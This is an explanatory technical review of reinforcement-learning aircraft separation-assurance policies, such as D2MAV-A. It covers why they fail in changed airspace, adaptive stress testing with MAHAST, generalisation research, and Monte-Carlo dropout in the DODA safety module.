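# Robustness of reinforcement-learning collision avoidance in changed environments, and safety modules using Monte-Carlo dropout and execution-time augmentation

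## What does a learned collision-avoidance policy do, and what counts as a change of environment?

Separation assurance means keeping aircraft at least a set minimum distance apart by advising on speed, heading or altitude early enough for gentle manoeuvres. Human controllers still do most of this work, with each team responsible for one block of airspace, called a sector. Since the late 2010s, several research groups have trained neural networks for the same job using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns through trial and error to increase a numerical score.

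In simulation, these networks can reach near-perfect results in the sector where they trained, but aircraft may start to come too close to one another when routes change, traffic gets heavier or position data gets poorer. Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021), in *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, proposed a safety module that doesn't require retraining the network. The module, called DODA (for dropout and data augmentation), runs the network several times under small random disturbances and acts on the pooled result. Whether this approach makes sense depends on what the network does at each decision and what has changed in its environment.

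### Early advice and last-moment rescue

Airliners already carry an automatic system, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision with another aircraft may be less than a minute away. ACAS X, a newer family of systems, is meant to replace it. Its designers computed its advice using dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible outcomes to find the best action in each situation. In *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks*, Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden (2023) cite the approval of ACAS X by the US Federal Aviation Administration and the standards body RTCA as a model for how a learned system might win acceptance, but add that the process would need changes for neural networks.

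Separation assurance acts earlier than TCAS and maintains a much larger minimum distance between aircraft. When it works, TCAS does not need to intervene. The policies discussed here provide separation assurance, even where people loosely call them collision avoidance.

A *loss of separation* occurs when two aircraft come closer than the required minimum, which Guo and colleagues set at 3 nautical miles (5.6 km). A *near mid-air collision* (NMAC) is far more serious. Brittain and colleagues count one when two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. That horizontal limit is about a thirty-sixth of 3 nautical miles, so the number of one event is a poor guide to the number of the other. The meaning of *conflict* varies. In much air traffic research it means a predicted loss of separation that there is still time to prevent, but Guo and colleagues define it as a distance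 already below 3 nautical miles, which is the same as a loss of separation.

### One decision by one aircraft

For example, an airliner might be flying a fixed route that another route crosses ahead. Every 12 seconds, the interval at which en-route radar updates positions, its network receives the *state*, a list of numbers describing the aircraft and the traffic around it. The network returns probabilities for three *actions*, which are slowing down, holding speed and speeding up, and the aircraft takes one of them. The simulator then moves all the traffic forward and returns a number called the *reward*. The *policy* is the function from states to action probabilities, and training adjusts the network's weights to maximize the total reward over a whole flight.

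Most of this work uses BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator from TU Delft in the Netherlands. BlueSky models the speed range of each aircraft type, so a policy cannot stop a jet before a crossing and has to arrange the order in which aircraft arrive beforehand.

The reward in the DODA study has two parts. The first depends on $d$, the distance in nautical miles to the closest other aircraft:

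$$R(s) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } d < 3 \\ -\alpha + \delta d & \text{if } 3 \le d < 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second part subtracts a small charge $\psi$ for any change of speed. Guo and colleagues give no values for the three constants and ask only that $\alpha$ and $\delta$ keep the reward between −1 and 0. Brittain and Wei (2019), in *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, used the same graded penalty in an earlier policy with 0.1 for the first constant and 0.005 for the second, which satisfies that condition. (The parameter list for the later policy, D2MAV-A, prints 0.05 for the second. That would make the graded term positive everywhere between 3 and 10 miles and pay an aircraft for having a neighbour nearby, so it is presumably a misprint.)

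This example uses the 2019 values and a penalty of 0.001 for a speed change, as in D2MAV-A. Two aircraft 8.8 miles apart are approaching a crossing, and one of them either holds its speed or slows down once. The distances below are invented, but they are consistent with two jets closing at about 600 knots and a speed reduction of roughly 40 knots.

| Time | Distance if it holds | Reward | Distance if it slows | Reward |
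|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8.8 | −0.056 | 8.8 | −0.057 |
| 12 s | 6.8 | −0.066 | 6.9 | −0.0655 |
| 24 s | 4.8 | −0.076 | 5.0 | −0.075 |
| 36 s | 2.8 | −1 | 3.2 | −0.084 |
| Total | | −1.198 | | −0.2815 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the last row, where 0.4 miles separates a small penalty from a large one. At the first decision, slowing down earns slightly less immediate reward than holding. A policy that chose by immediate reward would therefore hold and lose separation 36 seconds later, so training has to use total reward.

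The graded penalties also accumulate. Fourteen decisions at a steady 5 miles, less than three minutes of flight, add up to a penalty of 1.05, which is more than the penalty for one loss of separation. So the reward penalizes losing separation but does not forbid it. Any safety the policy shows comes from how these penalties happened to balance in the traffic it trained on.

### How training changes the policy

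D2MAV-A learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). The network has two outputs, an actor that gives the probability of each action and a critic that estimates the total future reward from the current state. After a batch of simulated flights, the algorithm subtracts the critic's estimate from the reward that followed each action to get the *advantage*, $\hat{A}$. If slowing down turned out better than the critic estimated, the advantage is positive and the algorithm makes slowing down more likely in similar states.

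How much more likely is the delicate part. Several updates on the same batch of flights often wreck a policy, as Schulman and colleagues observed, because the batch describes the behaviour of the old policy and says less and less about the new one. PPO therefore maximises a clipped quantity,

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\min\left(r\hat{A},\ \operatorname{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)\right],$$

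in which $r$ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one, and $\epsilon$ is usually 0.2. Say the old policy slowed down with probability 0.30 in the situation of the table, and the advantage was positive. The objective improves as that probability climbs to 0.36 and is flat beyond it, so this sample gives no reason to go further. With a negative advantage the objective goes flat once the probability has fallen to 0.24. The minimum in the formula keeps the full penalty in place when a probability has moved the wrong way.

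The clipped version averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robot-control tasks, and the version without any limit averaged −0.39, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. After each round of updates, the algorithm discards the batch, collects a new one by flying with the new policy, and repeats.

D2MAV-A discounts future rewards by 1% per step, so a penalty three minutes away still counts for 86% of its full value. The average in the formula covers only simulated flights from the training sector.

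### D2MAV-A

Brittain, Yang and Wei designed D2MAV-A, the policy to which Guo and colleagues later attached their module. It replaced a series of networks that handled the changing number of nearby aircraft poorly, because a neural network takes an input of fixed length. In 2019, Brittain and Wei included only the three closest aircraft, chosen with hand-written rules. For example, an aircraft on a crossing route counted only until it reached the intersection. A successor processed the aircraft one after another through a recurrent network, so its output depended on their order.

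The aircraft making the decision is the *ownship*, and every other aircraft is an *intruder*. In the version that Guo and colleagues used, the state contains the ownship's location, speed, acceleration, heading and distance to the sector exit. For each intruder, it also contains location, speed, acceleration and heading, plus the distances from the ownship to the intruder, from the ownship to the intersection, and from the intruder to the intersection.

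An attention network reduces the intruders to one vector of fixed length. It works in four steps:

1. A small layer turns the ownship's features into a vector $s$ and each intruder's features into a vector $h_i$.
2. A learned matrix $W_1$ gives each intruder a relevance score, $s^{\top} W_1 h_i$.
3. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
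4. The network adds up the intruder vectors in those proportions and passes the sum through one further layer.

A fourth intruder would change the weights but not the length of the result. The network joins this result to the ownship's vector and passes both through two layers of 256 units, which produce the three action probabilities and the critic's estimate. Training sets $W_1$ along with the other parameters, so nobody has to specify which intruders matter.

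All aircraft share one network, which learns from their combined experience during training. In use, each aircraft runs its own copy on its own state, with no central controller. Two aircraft at the same crossing can therefore act differently, because their states differ. Throughout training, every aircraft's neighbours follow the same policy as it does, so any cooperation that emerges is fitted to neighbours that follow that policy.

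The designers trained a separate policy for each of three sectors, A, B and C, and collected 30 BlueSky runs in parallel for every update. A full training of 100,000 runs took three to five hours on one workstation, compared with five to eight days for the older networks. They then froze the weights and simulated 200 test runs per sector, with the same routes but newly drawn arrival times. The score is the number of aircraft that leave the sector without a loss of separation. Each run contains 30 aircraft. Brittain and Wei state this number for the 2019 policy, and the plots of D2MAV-A's results show 30 as the optimum.

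D2MAV-A averaged 29.99 in sector A and exactly 30 in B and C. The average for A and its standard deviation of 0.141 match a single pair of aircraft losing separation in one run out of 200. The recurrent predecessor scored between 29.57 and 29.95. In sector A, D2MAV-A held speed at 92% of its decisions, while the predecessor, which had trained without a penalty for speed changes, did so at 1% and switched constantly between slow and fast.

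These are strong results for the sectors concerned, but 200 runs without a loss of separation are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a loss in about one run in 67, a rate no aviation authority would accept. A policy that picked actions at random also scored 17.77 in sector A, 10.36 in B and 17.45 in C, so a score in the low twenties is only a few points above random in A and C.

### Four kinds of change

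All of those tests used the training routes. Research on learned separation has since moved to other designs and simulators, including the one Yarramreddy, De Alvear Cardenas and colleagues describe in a NASA memorandum, *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Aziz and Wei, in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, propose a transformer policy partly because current methods still often overfit, meaning they fit their training conditions too closely to work well elsewhere.

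"Elsewhere" covers at least four different things.

**Route geometry** changes when routes cross at different angles, merge instead of crossing, or meet at more points. Guo and colleagues tested this most directly by training D2MAV-A on the simplest of four layouts and running it unchanged on the other three.

**Traffic density** changes when aircraft enter at shorter or longer intervals. The usual interval on each route in these studies is 3 to 6 minutes. Guo and colleagues also tried 2.6 to 3 minutes, which puts roughly 60% more aircraft per hour on a route, and 6 to 10 minutes, which cuts the flow by almost half. Density is different from the total number of aircraft. The D2MAV-A paper varied the total from 10 to 100 without retraining and found no loss of performance, but the aircraft still arrived at the old intervals, so the longer runs were no more crowded at any given moment. The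 network can handle any number of intruders because of its input format. Its attention weights always sum to 1, so it averages over intruders, and several intruders with identical features would produce the same vector as one. Only tests at shorter intervals can show whether the policy also makes good decisions in crowded airspace.

**Vehicle behaviour** changes when the other aircraft respond differently from those in training. They may be a different type with different speed limits, follow a different policy, or follow none. Brittain and colleagues varied the share of aircraft equipped with a separation policy in simulated air-taxi traffic over New York, and compared a version of D2MAV-A that could also change altitude with their newer policy, SACD-A. They measured the risk ratio, which is the probability of an NMAC with the policy divided by the probability without any policy. Changing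 only the share of equipped aircraft reversed the ranking of the two policies. D2MAV-A did better when at most 75% of aircraft were equipped. Above that, SACD-A did better, and its risk ratio fell to 0.05 once at least 95% carried it. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sharifi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a related case, in which drones from different fleets share airspace.

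**Sensing and communication** change when the data that reach the policy become wrong, late or incomplete. Brittain and colleagues added random errors to ADS-B, the radio broadcast in which each aircraft reports its own position. The horizontal errors had a standard deviation of about 11 metres, which is small compared with the 500-foot horizontal limit for an NMAC. The altitude errors had a standard deviation of 100 feet, equal to the vertical limit. SACD-A with noisy data still had a lower risk ratio than D2MAV-A with perfect data, but SACD-A had trained on about nine times as many simulated steps, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the algorithm. In a harsher test, some aircraft received no information about intruders for their entire flight. Risk rose for both policies as more aircraft lost their data, but more for D2MAV-A.

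Changes in geometry, density or vehicle behaviour alter the world itself. The policy still receives an accurate state, but the action it learned for such states may no longer be right, or the state may be unlike any in training. Sensing and communication faults alter the information about the world. The traffic and the right action are the same as before, but the policy receives a description of a different situation and responds to that. More accurate sensors would fix only the second kind of problem.

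When all the aircraft in a sector run the same policy, one kind of change can cause the other. An aircraft that loses its data link lacks information about the others, so it no longer slows down for them. Neighbours with working links still receive accurate data about that aircraft, but it no longer behaves like the aircraft in training.

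## Why can a policy that is safe in one airspace fail in a slightly different one?

A trained policy returns an action for any correctly formatted list of numbers, whether or not its training included anything similar. Guo and colleagues built DODA for unseen environments because the policy alone lost separation more often there. The policy can fail for several reasons, and all of them can apply in a single new sector.

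### Features that belong to one sector

Some inputs have meaning only in the sector where the policy trained. Guo, Brittain and Wei (2023), in *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, tested DD-MARL, a predecessor of D2MAV-A whose state includes a route identifier and the distance to the intersection. Such a network can learn during training that aircraft on route 2 should give way to aircraft on route 1. In another sector, route 2 might be the busier route, or might not cross route 1 at all, but the network would still be more likely to slow aircraft on route 2. "Distance to the intersection" is also ambiguous in a sector with two intersections. D2MAV-A receives the aircraft's location, which allows the same kind of shortcut, and the SACD-A policy of Brittain and colleagues even receives the time of day.

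A policy can also fail to use a feature that does keep its meaning. Suppose two aircraft fly at equal speed on crossing routes, and one still has $s$ miles to go when the other reaches the intersection. If their headings differ by an angle $\theta$, the closest they come to each other is

$$d_{\min} = s\,\cos(\theta/2).$$

Where routes cross at 60°, a lead of 4 miles gives a closest distance of 3.5 miles, which is safe under a 3-mile minimum. At 120°, the same lead gives 2 miles, which is a loss of separation. D2MAV-A receives both headings, so it can tell these crossings apart. But if every crossing in the training sector has the same angle, a policy that ignores the angle earns as much reward as one that uses it correctly, so training doesn't favour using it.

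Designers can remove some of these shortcuts. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) trained a policy to steer one aircraft around another. To help the policy generalise, they replaced absolute positions with distances and angles to the goal and to the other aircraft. They also started the two aircraft at random points on a circle, flying towards its centre, so that the policy would train on many crossing angles, which relative positions alone would not have provided.

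### Inputs outside the trained range

Training constrains a network's output only where there is training data. Beyond that, the output depends on how the learned function happens to continue.

For example, suppose a training sector is 80 miles long and its only crossing lies near the exit. Holding speed is nearly always right at the entrance, so the network might learn a score for holding that rises with distance from the exit, from 0 at the exit to 2 at the entrance, while the score for slowing down stays at 0. (These numbers are invented, and speeding up is left out.) The softmax turns a score of 2 into an 88% probability of holding. In a sector 140 miles long, if the score keeps rising in a straight line, it reaches 3.5 at the entrance, and the probability of holding is 97%. If the new sector has a crossing just after the entrance, the policy assigns its highest probability to holding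 where it should be preparing to slow down. A high probability for one action is therefore weak evidence that the policy was trained on similar situations.

Each input can also stay within the range seen in training while the combination of inputs is new. Training may have included aircraft 5 miles away and aircraft on three different routes, but never three aircraft that were all 5 miles away, each on a different route. Denser traffic tends to produce such new combinations, and checking the range of each input separately would miss them.

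### Small errors that lead to unfamiliar states

A separation policy's mistake changes the traffic it has to handle 12 seconds later, unlike an image classifier's mistake, which has no effect on the next picture.

Suppose an airliner follows a slower one on the same route and closes at 40 knots, or 0.13 miles per decision. In the training sector, the policy reliably slowed the airliner when the gap reached 6 miles. In a new sector, one of the problems above makes it hold speed for 15 more decisions, which shrinks the gap to 4 miles. A well-trained policy rarely got into this position during training, so it had little practice getting out of it. If it keeps holding speed, the aircraft will lose separation in 90 seconds.

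PPO probably makes this worse because it learns only from the policy's latest flights. Near the end of training, the policy already avoids most trouble in its own sector, so these flights contain fewer emergencies to learn from.

These errors have many chances to start during a long flight. If each decision has a 1% chance of permanently taking an aircraft out of familiar states, a flight of 75 decisions (15 minutes) has a 53% chance of ending up outside them. Even a 0.1% chance per decision gives a 7% chance per flight.

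Osipychev and colleagues met a related problem when they moved their policy towards a real aircraft, a single-engine Cessna 208 Caravan. They had trained it for about 100 million steps in a simplified two-dimensional simulator with deliberately cautious limits:

| Quantity | Training simulator | Cessna 208 |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed (m/s) | 50 to 100 | 31 to 100 |
| Acceleration along the path (m/s²) | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.8 to 0.5 |
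| Turn rate (degrees per second) | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 |

The Cessna could carry out any command the policy could give, but connecting the policy's output directly to the vehicle's controller was unreliable and caused oscillations. The researchers blame the mismatch in dynamics, made worse because a learned policy can succeed without producing smooth actions. They don't report how large the oscillations were. Delay is a likely mechanism. If the aircraft takes longer to begin a turn than the simulated one did, the next observation shows too little turn, so the policy commands more and the aircraft overshoots. Even when cautious limits keep every command feasible, the aircraft may respond differently from the simulated one the policy trained on.

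Osipychev and colleagues addressed this by running the policy only in the simplified simulator it was trained in. At the start of an avoidance manoeuvre, the system runs the policy in this simulator, records the resulting path as 19 waypoints spaced 20 seconds apart, and adds a final waypoint from the original route. The aircraft's ordinary controller then follows this path and corrects for differences in position and arrival time. Errors still accumulate between the planned and actual flight, so a separate monitor can request a new plan or switch to a backup. In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the policy avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. In most of the failures, the two aircraft were already too close at the start. Osipychev and colleagues conclude that the system needs an additional safety layer.

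### Copies of one policy fail together

When all aircraft use the same network, a second aircraft is a poor safeguard against the first one's mistakes. If two independent controllers each misjudge a certain kind of crossing 1% of the time, both misjudge it once in 10,000 crossings. But two copies of one policy misjudge the same states, so if both aircraft are in similar states, both may fail in close to one crossing in 100.

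A policy can also fail when two aircraft are in symmetric positions. Suppose they will reach a crossing at the same moment, and each independently slows down with probability 0.9 and otherwise holds its speed. They break the tie only if they act differently, which has a probability of 18% per decision. Most of the time, both slow down and remain on course to meet. In the training sector, the network could use location or route number to decide which aircraft gives way. In a new sector, both aircraft may look like the one that should yield, or both like the one with priority.

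Brittain and colleagues tested what happens when this shared behaviour breaks down, across a range of lost-communication and missing-equipment conditions. They used a fleet of 100 air taxis and 100 randomly chosen three-hour windows. Unequipped aircraft flew at their planned speed and altitude, while aircraft without communication still ran the policy.

D2MAV-A beat SACD-A when many aircraft were unequipped but lost to it when many had no communication. Neither kind of aircraft reacts to its neighbours, so that alone can't explain the reversal. But an unequipped aircraft flies a steady plan, while one without communication acts on an empty list of intruders, which in training would have meant an empty sky. Perhaps D2MAV-A made riskier speed and altitude changes in that state, though this can't be confirmed from the published curves, which show overall risk.

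It is also unclear whether Brittain and colleagues retrained the policies for each setting in the sweep. They write that "the algorithms must learn and adapt to the non-cooperative aircraft", which could be read either way. If they did retrain them, the results show how hard each setting is to learn and are weaker evidence of how a fixed policy copes with a change.

### Searching for failures with adaptive stress testing

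Random simulation is an inefficient way to find such failures because a good policy rarely fails in it. Adaptive stress testing trains a second program to make the policy fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) used this method to test prototypes of ACAS X, the last-moment collision avoidance system.

At each step, the search program chooses a disturbance $x$, such as a pilot's turn or climb, from those that a statistical model of flight allows. The simulator then moves the aircraft and the search program receives a reward:

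$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in an NMAC} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed reward, $d$ is the closest distance between the aircraft, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability density of the disturbance in state $s$. Because of the distance term, a path without a collision scores higher the closer the aircraft came to each other. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Take two paths to a collision, one with three disturbances of probability 0.1 each and one with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001. Their logarithms add up to −6.9 and −9.4, so the first path scores higher, even though most steps of the second are more probable.

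Without this term, the search would mostly find absurd failures. As Lee and colleagues point out, a car can always swerve into oncoming traffic too late for anyone to react. Finding that collision reveals little about the other car's software.

A search of 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 simulations for each, found near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in 18. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds between the first advisory and the pilot's response. The pilot, now below the other aircraft, then followed an instruction to climb, and the NMAC occurred 36 seconds into the encounter. Other cases involved pilots who first manoeuvred against the advice, or sudden vertical manoeuvres just before the aircraft passed each other. The other 82 encounters may still contain failures that the search missed.

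Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, note that if the search finds the most likely failure, no other single failure path can be more likely. But adaptive stress testing needs accurate models of everyone in the simulation, and the search can settle on a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall.

### MAHAST

Earlier versions of adaptive stress testing examined one system at a time and varied either the behaviour of other vehicles or the environment. In their 2023 study, Guo and colleagues extended the method to traffic in which many aircraft use the policy, and called the result MAHAST (Multi-Agent Hybrid Adaptive Stress Testing). Guo's dissertation, *Safe and Trustworthy Deep Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Separation Assurance* (2023), presents MAHAST as a way to find failures and DODA as a way to reduce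 them.

MAHAST has three search programs, which Guo and colleagues call solvers. All of them use a BlueSky sector with two routes, one intersection and 30 aircraft per run:

1. The dynamic solver controls some of the aircraft through a PPO network that earns reward for getting close to others. Training assigns these adversaries to random positions in the traffic, so that the network can't memorise one arrangement.
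2. The static solver leaves every aircraft under the tested policy and changes the speed limits before each test. From earlier results, it estimates the number of failures $\mu$ and the uncertainty $\sigma$ of that estimate for each possible setting, then tries the one with the highest $\mu + k\sigma$. With $k = 2$, a setting with an estimate of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.4 scores 1.4, and beats a well-explored setting with 0.8 and 0.1, which scores 1.0.
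3. The hybrid solver chooses the minimum speed and the number of adversaries before the run, then controls those adversaries during it.

The results give the number of aircraft per run that came within 3 nautical miles of another aircraft. The first three rows are averages over 200 runs, and the last three are for the worst setting each search found.

| What the search controlled | Learned search | Random search |
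|---|---|---|
| 1 aircraft | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| 2 aircraft | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| 5 aircraft | 5.30 | 5.20 |
| Minimum speed | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Minimum and maximum speed | 5.40 | 2.60 |
| Minimum speed and 1, 2 or 5 aircraft | 7.00 | 4.80 |

A single adversary came too close to a policy-controlled aircraft in about 92% of runs, assuming each conflict adds two aircraft to the count, which fits the figures. With five adversaries, the learned search was barely better than random flying.

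The adversaries also caused more conflicts between aircraft they didn't control. With two adversaries, 0.34 aircraft per run were in conflicts between pairs of policy-controlled aircraft, compared with 0.21 under random flying. In further tests, where some aircraft lost communication and held their speed, the learned adversaries produced more of these conflicts in 9 of 12 combinations. One would expect this if an odd manoeuvre pushes one aircraft into a state unfamiliar to its policy, and that aircraft's response then disturbs the next.

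More worryingly, in lost-communication tests with one randomly flown aircraft and one that always held its speed, conflicts between the steady aircraft and policy-controlled ones involved 1.04 aircraft per run, compared with 1.05 for the randomly flown aircraft. On the same counting assumption, DD-MARL failed to avoid the steady aircraft in about half the runs, even though that aircraft was completely predictable and DD-MARL had accurate data about it and a wide range of speeds to choose from. So the main difficulty was probably the lack of cooperation, and unpredictable movement seems to have added little.

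The speed-limit results are harder to interpret. The aircraft normally had calibrated airspeeds between 156 and 346 knots, but the search could raise the minimum to 280 and lower the maximum to 300, shrinking the usable range from 190 knots to 20. Even an ideal controller limited to speed changes might lose separation in that range, so some of the failures may have been unavoidable. The six values in the last three rows are also all multiples of 0.2, as they would be if each setting ran only five or ten times. Averages from so few runs would be noisy, and picking the worst of many noisy averages tends to exaggerate how bad that setting is.

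Unlike the reward Lee and colleagues used, MAHAST's reward has no term for likelihood. MAHAST can therefore show that a failure exists and how severe it can be, but not how often it would happen in real traffic. The search also kept the routes and arrival intervals fixed, so it did not cover the changes in geometry and density that DODA was built to handle.

### How many environments does training need?

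Video games offer more controlled evidence about new layouts, because a program can generate thousands of levels with the same rules. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained policies with PPO on different numbers of levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. All policies trained for 256 million steps, so those with fewer levels repeated each one more often.

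The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five training runs, for a small network and a deeper one:

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
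| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both the small and the deeper network were almost perfect in training but failed on a third of new levels. The small network's training score was misleading because it fell as the network got better at new levels. The deeper network needed fewer training levels to close the gap between its performance in training and on new levels, but it had no advantage with 100. In a harder maze game, a gap remained even after training on 20,000 mazes.

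These results suggest that near-perfect scores in a training sector are weak evidence of how a policy will perform in another sector. The CoinRun numbers don't transfer directly to aviation, since CoinRun policies work from images and separation policies from a short list of measurements. But each D2MAV-A policy trained on one route layout with varying arrival times, so its training included hardly any variety in geometry.

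Cobbe and colleagues then tried to improve policies trained on 500 levels. Dropout, which randomly switches off units, narrowed the gap between training and new levels, but less than a penalty on large weights did. Masking random parts of the image also helped. Adding random actions or rewarding more varied actions helped more than any of these. Cobbe and colleagues also report that Farebrother, Machado and Bowling found in 2018, using different modes of Atari games, that dropout and weight penalties both helped policies learn more general features. These gains are not evidence for DODA, because all of these methods change how the network trains, while DODA applies its dropout and disturbed inputs only when the policy is in use.

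### Uncertainty about which environment this is

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that reinforcement learning has a problem beyond ordinary overfitting, even when the new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones. Better networks and more data may therefore not be enough to fix failures like those in CoinRun.

One example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map that shows exactly where the otters are. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so it learns to use the maps because that earns the most reward. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better in new zoos by looking through the windows, even though the maps contain all the necessary information.

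In the training sector, a separation policy might use location to time its speed changes, because this leaves the smallest safe gap with the fewest changes. A policy that kept larger gaps and tracked how they developed might work better in an unknown sector, but it would earn slightly less reward in training because every speed change reduces the reward.

Ghosh and colleagues make this precise. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the training experience, $\mathcal{M}$ a possible environment, and $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ the average total reward of policy $\pi$ in that environment. Many environments are consistent with the same experience, some more probable than others. The right measure of a policy is its average over all of them:

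$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right].$$

The resulting problem is called an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden, in this case which environment the aircraft is in. Even perfect position data may not reveal what kind of sector that is. This is model uncertainty, which better sensors would not reduce.

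A policy can be optimal in almost every possible environment and still be a bad choice. Suppose speeding up through a gap gives a reward of 1 in 90% of the sectors that fit the training experience and −19 in the other 10%, while holding speed always gives 0. Always speeding up is the best policy in nine sectors out of ten, but its average reward is 0.9 − 1.9 = −1. Even choosing between the two actions with equal probability does better, averaging −0.5.

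The best policy also has to learn from what happens during the episode. In one experiment, a program had to guess the label of a clothing image, losing a point for each wrong guess until it guessed correctly. A standard reinforcement-learning policy repeated the same wrong label indefinitely, because its first guess had always been correct in training. A version that ruled out labels it had already tried did much better on new images, although both did equally well in training. A separation policy can get stuck in a similar way. If it holds speed and the gap between aircraft shrinks faster than in training, that is evidence that the sector is different, but D2MAV-A can't use this evidence because it has no memory of earlier decisions. SACD-A has a little memory, because its state includes the previous action.

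The theorems show how badly a policy can fail in constructed examples, but ordinary traffic may not resemble those examples. The formula also assumes that the set of possible environments includes the real one and gives it a sensible probability. This assumption is reasonable for another crossing of a familiar type, but much less so for a sensor fault that nobody considered.

### What follows for pooling several policies

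Ghosh and colleagues prove that training several policies and combining their advice can fail when the environment is uncertain, even if each policy is perfect in its own environment.

Suppose there are two equally likely sectors. In sector A, the reward is 1 for speeding up and −2 for slowing down. In sector B, these two rewards are swapped. Holding speed gives 0 in both. A policy trained in A always speeds up, and a policy trained in B always slows down. When the sector is unknown, either action averages −0.5, as does any mixture of them, so holding speed is best. But neither policy ever chooses to hold, so no vote or average over the two can produce it.

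This is why Ghosh and colleagues link their policies during training. Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels. Each policy $\pi_i$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \mathcal{L}_i^{RL} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\left(\pi_i \,\|\, \max_j \pi_j\right)\right],$$

where the first term is the usual PPO objective and the second is a penalty for differing from the combined policy. In use, LEEP takes the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, and rescales these values so that they sum to 1. If three policies give an action 10% and the fourth gives it 90%, a plain average gives it 30%, but LEEP gives it 50%. A majority vote would ignore the fourth policy completely.

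LEEP, trained on 200 levels each of four games from Procgen, a set of games with generated levels, beat PPO on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 maze levels, PPO got worse on new mazes as training went on and ended up below the random policy it had started from, while LEEP did not. Pooling policies without the penalty improved on PPO but didn't match LEEP. Linked policies combined by a plain average also did worse than LEEP. So in these games, the joint training and the combination rule mattered as well as the pooling.

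DODA leaves out the joint training. Every run uses weights from one training process, with random units switched off and the inputs slightly disturbed. If those weights encode a shortcut learned from the training sector, all the runs can choose the same wrong action.

Randomness alone doesn't solve this either. Ghosh and colleagues describe a tree of left and right turns in which the goal lies at either the far left or the far right. The best policy without memory picks a side at random on the first turn and then keeps going that way, so it succeeds half the time. If it also took a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later level, its success rate in a ten-level tree would fall to 19%. Randomness helps where the policy is uncertain but does harm elsewhere, so it matters for DODA whether the runs disagree more in unfamiliar traffic than in familiar traffic.

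## What does Monte-Carlo dropout measure, and does it recognise unfamiliar situations?

Monte-Carlo dropout measures how much a network's output varies when some of its units are randomly switched off. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that this variation can approximate model uncertainty, which should be higher in unfamiliar traffic. But their result only covers networks trained in a particular way, and in two early reinforcement-learning tests the output did not reliably vary more in unfamiliar states.

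### Dropout in training and in use

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. For each training example, the training program switches off each unit with a fixed probability $p$, the *dropout rate*. The pattern of switched-off units is called a *mask*, and each example gets a new one. In a layer of 256 units, the size D2MAV-A uses, a rate of 0.2 switches off about 51 units at a time. This keeps a unit from depending on any particular other unit, which may be off for the next example.

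After training, engineers normally turn dropout off and use the whole network, rescaled so that the average signal stays the same. Monte-Carlo dropout keeps dropout on. The program sends the same input through the network $n$ times with different masks, takes the average output as the prediction, and treats the spread of the outputs as a sign of uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. The passes are independent, so they can run in parallel.

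### Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

Ordinary training picks one set of weights. Bayesian inference instead gives every possible set $\omega$ a probability in light of the training data $\mathcal{D}$, and averages their predictions:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\omega.$$

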